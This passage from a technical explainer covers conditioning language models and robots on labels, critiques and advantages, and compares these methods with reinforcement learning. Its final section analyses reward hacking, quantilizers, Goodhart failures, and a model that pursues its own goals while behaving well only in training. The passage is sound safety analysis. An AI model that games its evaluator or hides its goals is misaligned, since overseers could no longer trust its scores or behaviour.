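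When the researchers introduced the tag only during finetuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that a tag has to be present from the start, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues. However, they say the comparison model had standard pretraining, so it probably lacked the rewritten texts and refusals too, and the tags may not explain the whole difference. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines timing more directly by varying when the tags and rewritten texts enter pretraining.

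Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, is a finetuning method for examples that teach a useful skill together with an unwanted habit. The developer labels every training example with an instruction that asks for the habit, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. In a simple demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction to speak Spanish later answered in English, but still in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did little to make Spanish the model's general habit.

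This differs from asking for "good" because the finished model needs no label. One weakness is that the model has learned to produce the unwanted behaviour on request, so a user who writes a similar instruction may get it.

### Whole critiques as labels

A score loses information, since a correct but rambling answer and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the critique itself as the label and calls the result a feedback-conditional policy.

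1. A model with 7 billion parameters answers a large set of questions, eight times each. The program keeps one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and drops questions where all eight answers were right or all were wrong.
2. Another model, GPT-5-nano, writes a critique of each answer.
3. The first model trains to produce the answer, given the question and the critique.
4. To use the model, the program puts a favourable critique in front of the question.
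5. For further training, the model answers new questions with favourable critiques in front of them. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh critique of each answer, and the model trains on the answers with these new labels.

The last step is hindsight relabelling. If the program requested a clear and correct answer but got a confused one, the model trains on that answer with the label "confused" instead.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The main competing method was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

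| Training | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Imitating only correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Critiques, fixed data | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Critiques, then fresh answers and critiques | 38.7 | 47.8 |

With fixed data, critiques did slightly worse than filtering. Nearly all of the improvement in maths came from collecting fresh answers. Conditioning and GRPO did about equally well when they used fresh answers.

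Unlike some Decision Transformers, this model clearly responded to its label. On one maths test, it scored 68.5% with a favourable critique and 17.1% with a damning one. When the critique mentioned unnecessary code, 74% of the model's answers contained code. An ordinary instruction-following model from the same family scored between 76% and 78% whichever critique it received.

Results were 2.5 points lower with critiques in the style of a casual user than with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer. The loss is fairly small given that casual feedback is much easier to collect.

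When favourable critiques in the repeated rounds praised an answer for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and shortened them again. Training became unstable until the researchers removed critiques that mentioned length. Repeated training can therefore amplify a flawed criterion even when the model learns only by imitation.

The method also depends on scores more than its title suggests. The program selected answers by whether they were correct, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques were favourable. GRPO also used those scores. In maths, a developer can often check the final answer exactly, so the result doesn't show that training on critiques works as well as reinforcement learning with an exact check.

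Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from feedback in words, that models that learn from critiques may follow them even when the critiques are wrong. This risk mainly applies to methods that train a model to revise an earlier answer in response to a critique. Wrong critiques cause a different problem for a feedback-conditional policy, because they attach the wrong label to an answer.

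Self-distillation from a feedback-conditioned teacher is a newer way to use critiques. The model first answers a question without feedback. A copy of the model, called the teacher, then receives the question and feedback on that answer, such as the error message from a failed program. The teacher recalculates the probability of each token in the answer, and training moves the original model's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the feedback exposes a mistake in one line, the tokens in that line become less likely while the rest barely change. A single score for the whole answer can't show which line is wrong. After training, the model also doesn't need a critique in its prompt. But the method works only if the model can use the feedback well enough to be a useful teacher.

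### How does conditioning compare with reinforcement learning?

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared conditioning with filtering, weighting and PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. They collected about 100,000 answers, scored them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For conditioning, they wrote the score into the prompt as a number. For PPO, the model generated its own answers to the same prompts.

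| Method | GPT-4's rating (1 to 10) | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning, the starting point | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 52.5 |
| Reward weighting | 5.62 | 89 |
| Conditioning | 7.06 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human judges also ranked conditioning first and PPO second. They looked at how rich, clear and friendly the answers were, and ignored whether they were true.

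The comparison put filtering at a disadvantage because the filter kept every answer with an above-average score, and a stricter one might have done better. Hu and colleagues asked the conditioned model for a score of 5, five standard deviations above the average, and found that this worked well even though most of the data lay between −2.5 and 2.5. They did little tuning of any of the methods, and PPO's training time came from an early system that its developers had not fully optimised.

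Weighting did badly here, as it had for Korbak and colleagues. Conditioning did as well as PPO with about an eighth of the computation, but reinforcement learning became the standard way to improve language models after pretraining.

The early success of reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. Tayal and colleagues point to a 2022 result in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences outperformed the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same approach then produced ChatGPT, so developers had a proven method to build on.

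Reinforcement learning can also favor highly rated text more strongly than conditioning does. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak shows that the ideal result is then the exponential weighting described earlier, with the strength of the penalty, β, as the temperature. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is good and β is 1, this is exactly conditioning on "good". A smaller β favors good text more strongly. Suppose a model writes a careful answer 20% of the time and a sloppy one 80% of the time, and raters approve of 90% of the careful answers and 45% of the sloppy ones. Conditioning on approval raises the share of careful answers to 33%, and reinforcement learning with β = 0.25 raises it to 80%. Guidance with a weight of 4 would do the same in theory, but it requires running the network twice for every token.

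The biggest reason is probably fresh data. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, collecting new answers added about ten points in maths, while the choice between critiques and GRPO made almost no difference. The main practical advantage of conditioning is that it can learn from a fixed dataset with a simple training program, and a developer who collects new answers anyway loses that advantage.

Results in maths and programming then strengthened the case for reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. A program can easily check millions of answers in these fields, and whether an answer is correct is most of what matters, so critiques have less to add. Luo and colleagues tested on reasoning tasks because numerical rewards had been so successful there. Conditioning has more to offer where feedback is varied and hard to reduce to one number, but few studies have directly compared the two approaches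 in such settings.

### Labels in released models

The best-known large model trained with such labels is PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that its developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. This would require much less labelling than Korbak and colleagues' own experiments, where almost every sentence had a token.

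Smaller models are easier to examine. Maini and colleagues publicly released SafeLM, their model trained with warning tags, along with much of its training data. NVIDIA released models trained with SteerLM, which lets users set the attributes themselves.

For most commercial models, the public doesn't know whether the training data contained quality labels. Users wouldn't notice the labels, because the provider can add a token for high quality to every request before it reaches the model.

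## How do robots improve by asking for better-than-usual actions?

Reinforcement learning overtook conditioning in language models largely because new answers are quick and easy to generate. A robot takes minutes to make a new attempt, and someone has to reset the table afterwards. Robot developers therefore have more to gain from reusing old attempts, including bad ones. Since late 2025, several groups have done this by labelling each recorded movement as better than usual or not, then asking the robot for better-than-usual ones.

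Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web. They then train it by behaviour cloning on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

### Why label actions instead of whole attempts?

Suppose a robot prepares an espresso perfectly for three minutes, then drops the cup. If every action is labeled with the return of the whole attempt, those three minutes of good work are labeled as part of a failure. In another attempt, the robot fumbles twice with the coffee holder but recovers and serves the drink, so the fumbles are labeled as part of a success. Over enough attempts, these errors would average out. But at 50 commands a second, a 200-second attempt contains 10,000 steps, and the robot's developers may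 have only a few hundred attempts to learn from.

An advantage label judges each short stretch of movement separately. The best-known example is RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, estimate the advantage as

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(state 50 steps later) − V(current state)

where V is the value function. The robot loses 1 point per step, so V is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. Suppose V predicts that a half-folded box needs another 3,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The robot got 100 steps closer in 50 steps, so the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50. If the box had sprung open and the prediction had risen to 3,100, the advantage would have been −150. Dropping the box a minute later would hardly change either label.

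This also reduces the credit that actions get for luck. Kumar and colleagues' advantage labels included all the luck in the rest of the attempt, whereas these labels are directly affected only by luck in the next 50 steps, about a second, because the value function replaces later events with an average. However, errors in the value function make the labels less accurate.

### RECAP step by step

The model π∗0.6 is a version of Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.6 that takes an advantage label as an extra input. Training goes as follows:

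1. *Learn from general demonstrations.* The value function and the policy train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots.
2. *Learn the task.* The policy trains on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, with every action labelled positive.
3. *Practise.* The robot attempts the task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
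4. *Update the value function.* It trains on all the data for the task so far.
5. *Label the actions.* The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action and labels it positive if the estimate is above a threshold set for that task.
6. *Retrain the policy.* It learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels.
7. *Ask for positive actions.* The robot practises again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

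The reward requires only a judgement of whether each attempt succeeded. It is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure, so a fast success scores higher than a slow one. The value function learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the camera images and the instruction. It trains directly on recorded returns, without dynamic programming. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate estimate might be better, but they found this one simple and very reliable.

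The label is ordinary text. The program inserts "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" into the model's input just before the actions. It leaves the label out 30% of the time, as guidance requires.

The threshold decides how good an action has to be to get a positive label. In the general training of step 1, about 30% of the demonstration data for each task gets a positive label, so even skilled human work is mostly labelled negative. During practice, usually about 40% of the robot's new attempts get a positive label. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues lowered the share to about 10%, because demonstrations alone had produced a reliable but slow robot.

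In every round, both networks restart from their general versions in step 1 instead of continuing from the previous round. This helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

### Human corrections

When an operator takes over, the program labels the operator's actions positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always make good corrections, but they also note that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The program therefore labels even a slow or clumsy correction as better than usual.

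They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, while autonomous practice improves finer points such as speed. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe to humanoid robots in shops and keeps the rule so that the policy consistently learns to recover from mistakes.

### A strict threshold or strong guidance?

A developer can push the policy towards better actions by raising the threshold for labelling an action as good before training, or by applying guidance afterwards. Frans and colleagues labelled any action with an advantage of zero or more as good, then adjusted the guidance weight. Amin and colleagues mainly adjusted the threshold. They found that high guidance weights can push actions to the edge of what the model has learned, which makes the robot's movements too aggressive. Guidance also affects only the part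 of their model that generates continuous movements, not the part that outputs text and other discrete tokens.

The threshold also has a theoretical advantage. With exact yes-or-no labels, raising it still favours better actions, whereas raising the guidance weight changes nothing.

Conditioning can make an action at most 2.5 times as likely when 40% of the actions in a state count as positive, and at most ten times as likely when only 10% do. But a stricter threshold leaves fewer positive examples, and a larger share of these are probably labeled positive because of errors in the value function. Amin and colleagues combined the threshold with moderate guidance weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where this helped.

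### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. They compared the final robots with the same model after step 2, before any practice.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
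| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Success was already high; throughput rose by 50% over two rounds |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box in a factory | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled over two rounds |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

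The amount of practice was modest. Each round of T-shirt folding used 300 attempts and no corrections. The espresso robot had a single round, with 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. Box assembly improved less steadily. After the first round, its success rate rose but it became slower overall. The large gain in throughput came only with the second round.

Another experiment tried to remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the model trained on demonstrations often got it wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from autonomous practice alone, but the appendix also lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the operators contributed.

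Amin and colleagues also compared conditioning with advantage-weighted regression and PPO on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same recorded attempts and value function. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was much slower. PPO stayed stable only when the researchers limited it to very small policy changes, and then it achieved little. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on the model from step 2.

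PPO was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on fresh data from the current policy. The result is still useful to robot developers because they can't collect fresh attempts every few training steps. The comparison also leaves out filtered behaviour cloning, which often matched conditioning in simulation. A developer with the same advantage estimates could clone only the positive actions, but we can't tell from these results how well that would work.

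### Speed, quality and mistakes in π0.7

Physical Intelligence's next model, from April 2026, replaced the advantage label with a description of how each attempt went. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, wanted a single model that could do many tasks without extra training for each one. They put three kinds of label into the prompt:

- *Speed* is the length of the attempt in steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
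- *Quality* is a person's score for the attempt, from 1 to 5.
- *Mistake* is true or false for each segment of an attempt. People mark the segments in which the robot does something wrong, such as failing to grasp an object.

A prompt for peeling vegetables might include "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." The speed and quality labels describe a whole attempt, as a return does. The mistake label can apply to only part of an attempt, such as a brief failed grasp, so it keeps some of the precision of advantage labels.

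At run time, the program always requests a quality of 5 and no mistakes. For speed, it requests the 15th percentile of attempt lengths for the task, so 15% of the recorded attempts were at least that fast. This is a sensible way to avoid impossible requests, but few recorded attempts may meet all three conditions at once. The program can also apply moderate guidance to these labels.

The labels allowed Ai and colleagues to train on failures, poor demonstrations and attempts by earlier robots. The resulting model was competitive with the specialised π∗0.6 models on their own tasks, and had higher throughput at varied laundry and box assembly. However, its training data included attempts those models made during practice, so it partly copied behaviour that RECAP had already improved. The result therefore doesn't show that people's labels can replace a value function.

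One version of the model was trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels, and another without the attempts that earlier robots had made by themselves. Both did worse than the full model on all the tasks from the π∗0.6 experiments, especially in throughput. The second result doesn't isolate the value of bad examples, because the removed data included the specialists' best attempts as well as their failures.

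Ai and colleagues tested the effect of poor data more directly, using T-shirts and shorts. They ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with and without the labels. Adding worse demonstrations could harm performance without the labels, but models trained with them kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell.

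The unlabelled model trained on the top 30% is a form of filtered behaviour cloning, so the test suggests that filtering discards something useful in poor demonstrations. The test covers one task, but it is better evidence on this point than the comparisons in the π∗0.6 paper.

### When the labels are wrong

RECAP subtracts one value estimate from another and compares the result with a threshold. Both estimates contain errors, and near the threshold a small error can turn a positive label into a negative one. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook. In the bowl task, a RECAP-style value function gave a positive label to only 71% of the frames that people had marked as good.

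ALIGN trains a network to predict the label directly. During training, the network sees two images from the same standard demonstration and learns to predict whether one comes more than 30 frames after the other. To label a new recording, it compares each image with the one 50 frames earlier. If the scene seems to have advanced by less than 30 frames' worth of normal work, the label is negative. ALIGN raised the share of good frames with a positive label to 79% on bowls, and from 86% to 89% on keys.

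These figures are less informative than they look. The annotators marked only the 20 or 30 frames after each retry or failure as bad, so a program that called every frame good would probably also have scored well. Whether the robot performs better matters more.

For each task, Wang and colleagues trained on 100 standard demonstrations and 100 successful ones that included deliberate errors and retries. They then ran each policy 30 times. One competing method, χ0, estimates progress within each stage of a task.

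| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the standard demonstrations | 47% | 7% |
| Cloning all demonstrations | 50% | 3% |
| RECAP-style labels in the prompt | 50% | 27% |
| χ0-style labels in the prompt | 57% | 33% |
| ALIGN's labels in the prompt | 70% | 40% |
| ALIGN's labels in every layer | 90% | 57% |

Better labels seem to have helped, but with 30 attempts per policy, the difference between 57% and 70% is only four successes. Wang and colleagues say their results don't establish that the better labels and the way the network receives them each help separately. ALIGN's labels also measure progress rather than advantage, and the network that assigns them never trains on examples of failure.

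A value function can also be wrong because it describes the wrong policy. RECAP trains its value function on demonstrations, corrections and attempts by older policies. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that its estimates may therefore not fit the policy currently being trained. For example, if the robot has just learned to recover from a bad grasp, an estimate based on older attempts may still give it little chance of success after one. In *ALOE*'s phone-assembly task, value estimates like RECAP's also gave high advantages to movements in which the gripper closed on nothing.

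Yang and colleagues instead used dynamic programming to estimate the value of each action under the current policy. As a precaution, they took the lowest of several estimates, which they used to weight actions instead of labelling them. Their method succeeded at folding laundry 59% of the time, compared with 45% when they used a value function like RECAP's. Each figure is uncertain by about six percentage points, so this is moderate evidence for the more complex method.

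### When the policy ignores the labels

In ALIGN's experiments, a label in the prompt passed through the large vision-language network before reaching the part that generates movements, and Wang and colleagues found that changing the label had little consistent effect on those movements. They then used the label to rescale the signals in every layer of the movement generator. With the same labels, this raised success from 70% to 90% on bowls and from 40% to 57% on keys.

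*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a similar experience with a prizewinning clothes-folding robot. The robot sometimes made the movements for one type of garment when its input correctly named another. The developer concluded that a single token was probably too weak a signal, and fed both the garment type and the advantage label into every layer.

Giving the network the label in every layer may not be enough by itself. Zhou and Levine tested a simple advantage-conditioned policy that did this, as in the work of Kumar and colleagues. Replacing the true labels with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates, so training did little to make the network use them. Asking for a higher advantage made no difference to performance on 20 simulated tasks. Switching to a transformer with more than twice as many parameters didn't help either.

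Differences in the data may explain why ALIGN did better. Its training set included many deliberate errors and retries, so good and bad actions occurred in similar situations. Zhou and Levine's data usually contained only one action for each state. Comparing π0.7 with and without its labels shows that labels in the prompt can also work, at least with a very large and varied training set.

### Shortening the practice cycle

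RECAP collects a batch of attempts, stops, retrains and starts again, so the robot may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before training can correct it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value as Memory*, kept the advantage labels but updated the policy and value function while the robot was still practising. With the same number of training steps, they could make eight times as many policy updates from new experience. Average success on tasks involving boxes, laundry and a magnetic toy bus was 33 percentage points higher than with training in batches.

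They also gave the policy the value function's recent predictions as an input, alongside the advantage label. Two moments can look the same on camera but require different actions, and the recent predictions show whether the robot has been making progress or is stuck. Adding this input raised average success by another 29 points in a separate comparison. The policy then needs the value function while the robot acts, whereas RECAP needs it only during training.

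Independent comparisons with RECAP itself are harder to find. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that official code was not available at submission, so it used an open-source reproduction. It trained the two methods on different kinds of experience and concluded that the results did not show either method to be better overall.

### Have the robots surpassed their demonstrators?

Advantage labels can, in principle, let a robot do better than its demonstrators. A policy that asks for better-than-usual actions at every moment can combine the best parts of different operators' work, which is a kind of stitching. The value function provides a common scale for comparing movements from different attempts. *D&A* (2026), a paper on automatic scoring for robots, also gives the chance to outperform the demonstrators as the main reason to condition on advantages instead of cloning.

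The experiments with π∗0.6 show clearly that a robot can outperform a policy that imitates its demonstrators, but not that it can outperform the demonstrators themselves, because the main comparisons are between versions of the robot. However, Amin and colleagues report that the T-shirt robot came close to the speed of the expert who collected the data, at which point people found it hard to provide useful corrections.

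Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 directly with people, mainly to test whether skills transfer between robots. Ten experienced operators folded shirts with a type of robot they had never used for the task, and π0.7 had no laundry data from that type either. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. This is impressive, but the operators were making their first attempts with an unfamiliar setup, so the result doesn't show that the model matches experts at their best.

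RECAP also has no strong way to discover new techniques, since it finds new actions only through human interventions and randomness in the policy.

People still do much of the evaluation. In RECAP, they judge the attempts, reset the scene and step in when the robot fails. The value function then turns their judgements into labels for individual actions. In π0.7, people score the attempts and mark the mistakes themselves. *D&A* replaces the human judge with a vision-language model, but it subtracts the same baseline from every return instead of predicting a value for each state. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the returns rank, so an action can again get credit for an easy starting position or for luck later in the attempt.

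## Is conditioning on approval safer than maximising it?

Most scores in these systems come from people or from a network that predicts people's judgements, and both make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Suppose couriers earn a bonus for punctuality and can tap "delivered" five minutes before reaching the door. A system that maximises recorded punctuality will do this on every trip once it discovers the trick. Some AI safety researchers argue that a conditioned model is less likely to cheat, because it only imitates deliveries that scored well, most of which were honest.

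### The case for conditioning

Image generation is a useful comparison. If a program adjusts a picture's pixels until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator asked for a cat produces an ordinary one, because it learned from ordinary pictures with captions.

Imitation may preserve human restraint in the same way. Couriers don't drive across flower beds, even though the punctuality score doesn't penalise it. A model that accurately imitates punctual couriers will stay off them too, while a maximiser will cross them if that saves time. A model that learns from recordings also doesn't need to try dangerous actions during training.

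Supporters of conditioning expect some of this protection to last when a model trains on its own attempts. A strange new strategy is rare at first, and the model still gives it a low probability even if it scored well. The strategy may therefore take many rounds of training to become common, which gives people time to notice it and lower its score.

The choice of target also matters, because good couriers regularly achieve a fairly high score by honest means, but the highest score on record may have required a trick. Asking for a fairly high score should therefore exploit raters less than searching for the maximum. It also keeps the model's outputs varied, which helps a user who wants several drafts.

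The people who make these arguments also have reservations about them. They present the case for restraint as a suggestive sketch that needs experiments. Imitation excludes useful new strategies along with harmful ones, and it requires people who can demonstrate the task safely. Safe demonstrations are realistic for running a kitchen but less so for managing a power grid. A model may also behave in new ways when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

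A harmful action may also closely resemble a good one. Tapping "delivered" early differs from tapping on time by only a few minutes, so the model may not treat it as unusual. Good imitation also doesn't reveal how the network produces its behaviour. A network might predict people by planning a few steps ahead, then plan differently in new conditions. Conditioning doesn't rule out a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well only during training.

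The argument about moderate targets has a similar limit, because asking for a high rating still exploits raters somewhat, and more so as the target rises. If the highest-scoring policies are the dangerous ones, it matters little whether a developer finds them by conditioning or by reinforcement learning. Conditioning also gives the network a harder learning problem, and its advantages are less clear for systems that act in the world than for those that write text.

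### A limit on how common an exploit can become

Jessica Taylor formalised part of this argument with a design called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how often people would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, with common actions still more likely than rare ones.

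No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. By Bayes' formula, the same limit applies to an ideal model conditioned on a score in the top fraction q of the data.

Suppose couriers tap early once in 10,000 deliveries, and an early tap always earns a top score. The table shows how quickly early tapping could spread if couriers in each round imitate the top-scoring fraction of the previous round's attempts.

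| Fraction imitated | Early taps after one round | Rounds until every delivery could have one |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.02% | 14 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2 |

The limit is much weaker over several rounds than over one. If each round conditions on the top 1% of attempts, the first raises the trick's share from 0.01% to 1%. The trick then makes up the entire top 1% of the new attempts, so a second round could raise its share to 100%.

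The limit also applies to harm. If the couriers cause an average of 5 cents of unrecorded damage per delivery, a policy that imitates the top 1% causes at most $5 per delivery on average. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on harm. A simpler system that accepts any good enough result might build a maximiser to do its work, since that is an effective way to get one. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if people almost never would.

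Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out what the guarantee requires. Carey writes the true value of a behaviour as its score plus a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and the demonstrations lose an average of k to it, then

average true value ≥ average score − k/q

where both averages are for the quantilizer. The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Unrecorded good deeds in the rest of the data could then cancel out terrible harm in the top 1%, so a harmless average would say nothing about that 1%. In that case, only imitating all of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

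*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to faulty measurements. It considers a robot that receives inflated rewards in a few places, such as a shower. A robot that seeks the highest reading goes to the shower, whereas a quantilizing robot explores first, then picks at random among all the places with high readings. Under the paper's assumptions, the quantilizing robot's average loss is close to zero if the faulty places are a small enough share of the total.

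### Where the limit stops applying

The limit holds only if the requested score appears in the data. Conditioning divides by how often a score occurred, so if it never occurred, the division is by zero and there is no correct answer for the network to learn. If earlier taps went with higher scores in the data, a real network might extend that pattern and tap earlier than any courier did.

Carey formalises this problem. If a policy might take an action that the base distribution never takes, its possible hidden losses are unlimited, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about that action. When Nguyen and colleagues asked networks for impossible returns, some collapsed and others behaved roughly as they did for lower ones. The second response is safer, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

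Labelling individual actions also weakens the limit. With the usual labels for the robot model π∗0.6, conditioning can make a single action up to 2.5 times as likely. Over ten choices, it could make a particular sequence up to about 9,500 (2.5¹⁰) times as likely. Conditioning generated text on the score of a complete answer avoids this compounding, because the limit then covers the whole answer. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

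Finally, the base distribution has to be reasonably safe. If couriers already tap early in 5% of deliveries, imitating only the highest-scoring 10% would raise that share to half if all the early taps fell in that group.

### When conditioning is the same as maximising

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a KL penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why some such restraint is necessary. Without it, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text, over and over, even if the scores are perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is the familiar exponential weighting:

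π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀ is the original model and r(x) is the score of text x.

A conditioned model can produce exactly the same distribution in two steps:

1. Draw a target score R with probability proportional to P(R) · exp(R/β), where P(R) is how often the original model earns that score.
2. Generate a text conditioned on R.

If a text x has score R, the model conditioned on R generates it with probability π₀(x)/P(R). Multiplying this by the probability of drawing R cancels P(R) and leaves the formula above. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer draws its targets in nearly this way, although it draws new ones as the game develops.

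So conditioning does not necessarily favour high scores less than reinforcement learning does. How the user chooses the target determines how strongly the model favours high scores. Suppose the original model uses an exploit once in 10,000 answers, and the evaluator scores that answer 5 points higher than the others, which all score the same.

| Method | Share of answers that use the exploit |
|---|---|
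| Conditioning on the top 1% | 1% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 1.5% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.5 | 69% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.25 | Almost 100% |

If the evaluator overrated the exploit by 10 points instead of 5, the exploit's share with β = 1 would rise from 1.5% to 69%. Its share under top-1% conditioning would stay at 1%, because that method uses only the ranking of the answers. This insensitivity to the size of the error is the most precise sense in which conditioning can be safer, and it requires the target to be a fraction of past attempts.

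Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalised version as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for finetuning language models, partly because methods that aim at a similar distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. Their view usefully separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. But treating the reward as evidence doesn't correct a misleading reward, and they acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training runs.

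Real training may also stop well before the theoretical optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty on distance from the original model raised the reward-model score at a given distance but did not improve true quality. Stopping training early can have much the same effect as the penalty.

### When high scores select for error

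Even a very cautious method can fail if the top scores mostly reflect the evaluator's mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the evaluator's error. They ask what happens to average quality when a developer conditions on U exceeding a threshold t and keeps raising t.

The answer depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, then under some technical conditions

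E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

as t increases. These conditions include the error having a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. The selected answers end up no better on average than the original model's. With light-tailed errors such as normal ones, independence and no upper limit on quality, the average quality of the selected answers instead grows without limit.

To illustrate the difference, suppose half of a model's answers are careful, with a quality of 1, and half are sloppy, with a quality of 0. The table gives the share of the highest-scoring answers that are careful, for three kinds of scoring error of roughly similar typical size.

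| Answers kept | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 73% | 68% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 73% | 52% |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace error has a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. With normal errors, a careful answer (quality 1) is much more likely to get a very high score than a sloppy one (quality 0). With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score usually means that the evaluator made a huge error, which is almost as likely for a sloppy answer as for a careful one. A developer who then keeps the top 0.1% of answers gets only slightly more careful answers than sloppy ones.

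The failure is called catastrophic because all the benefit of selection disappears, though the answers are no worse than before. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x². Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds at least about 10 points to the average, for a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 from one in ten billion to one in 10,000 adds at least as much, for a divergence of only 0.0013, so the penalty restrains more extreme errors less.

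Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores raised the score only slightly and required a huge KL divergence. These tests can't rule out rarer errors, and they measured the scores rather than the errors.

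Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores very good and very bad answers correctly, but its errors on answers with quality between −1 and 1 are normally distributed with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the most extreme scores come only from middling answers, so strict selection again brings average quality back to where it started.

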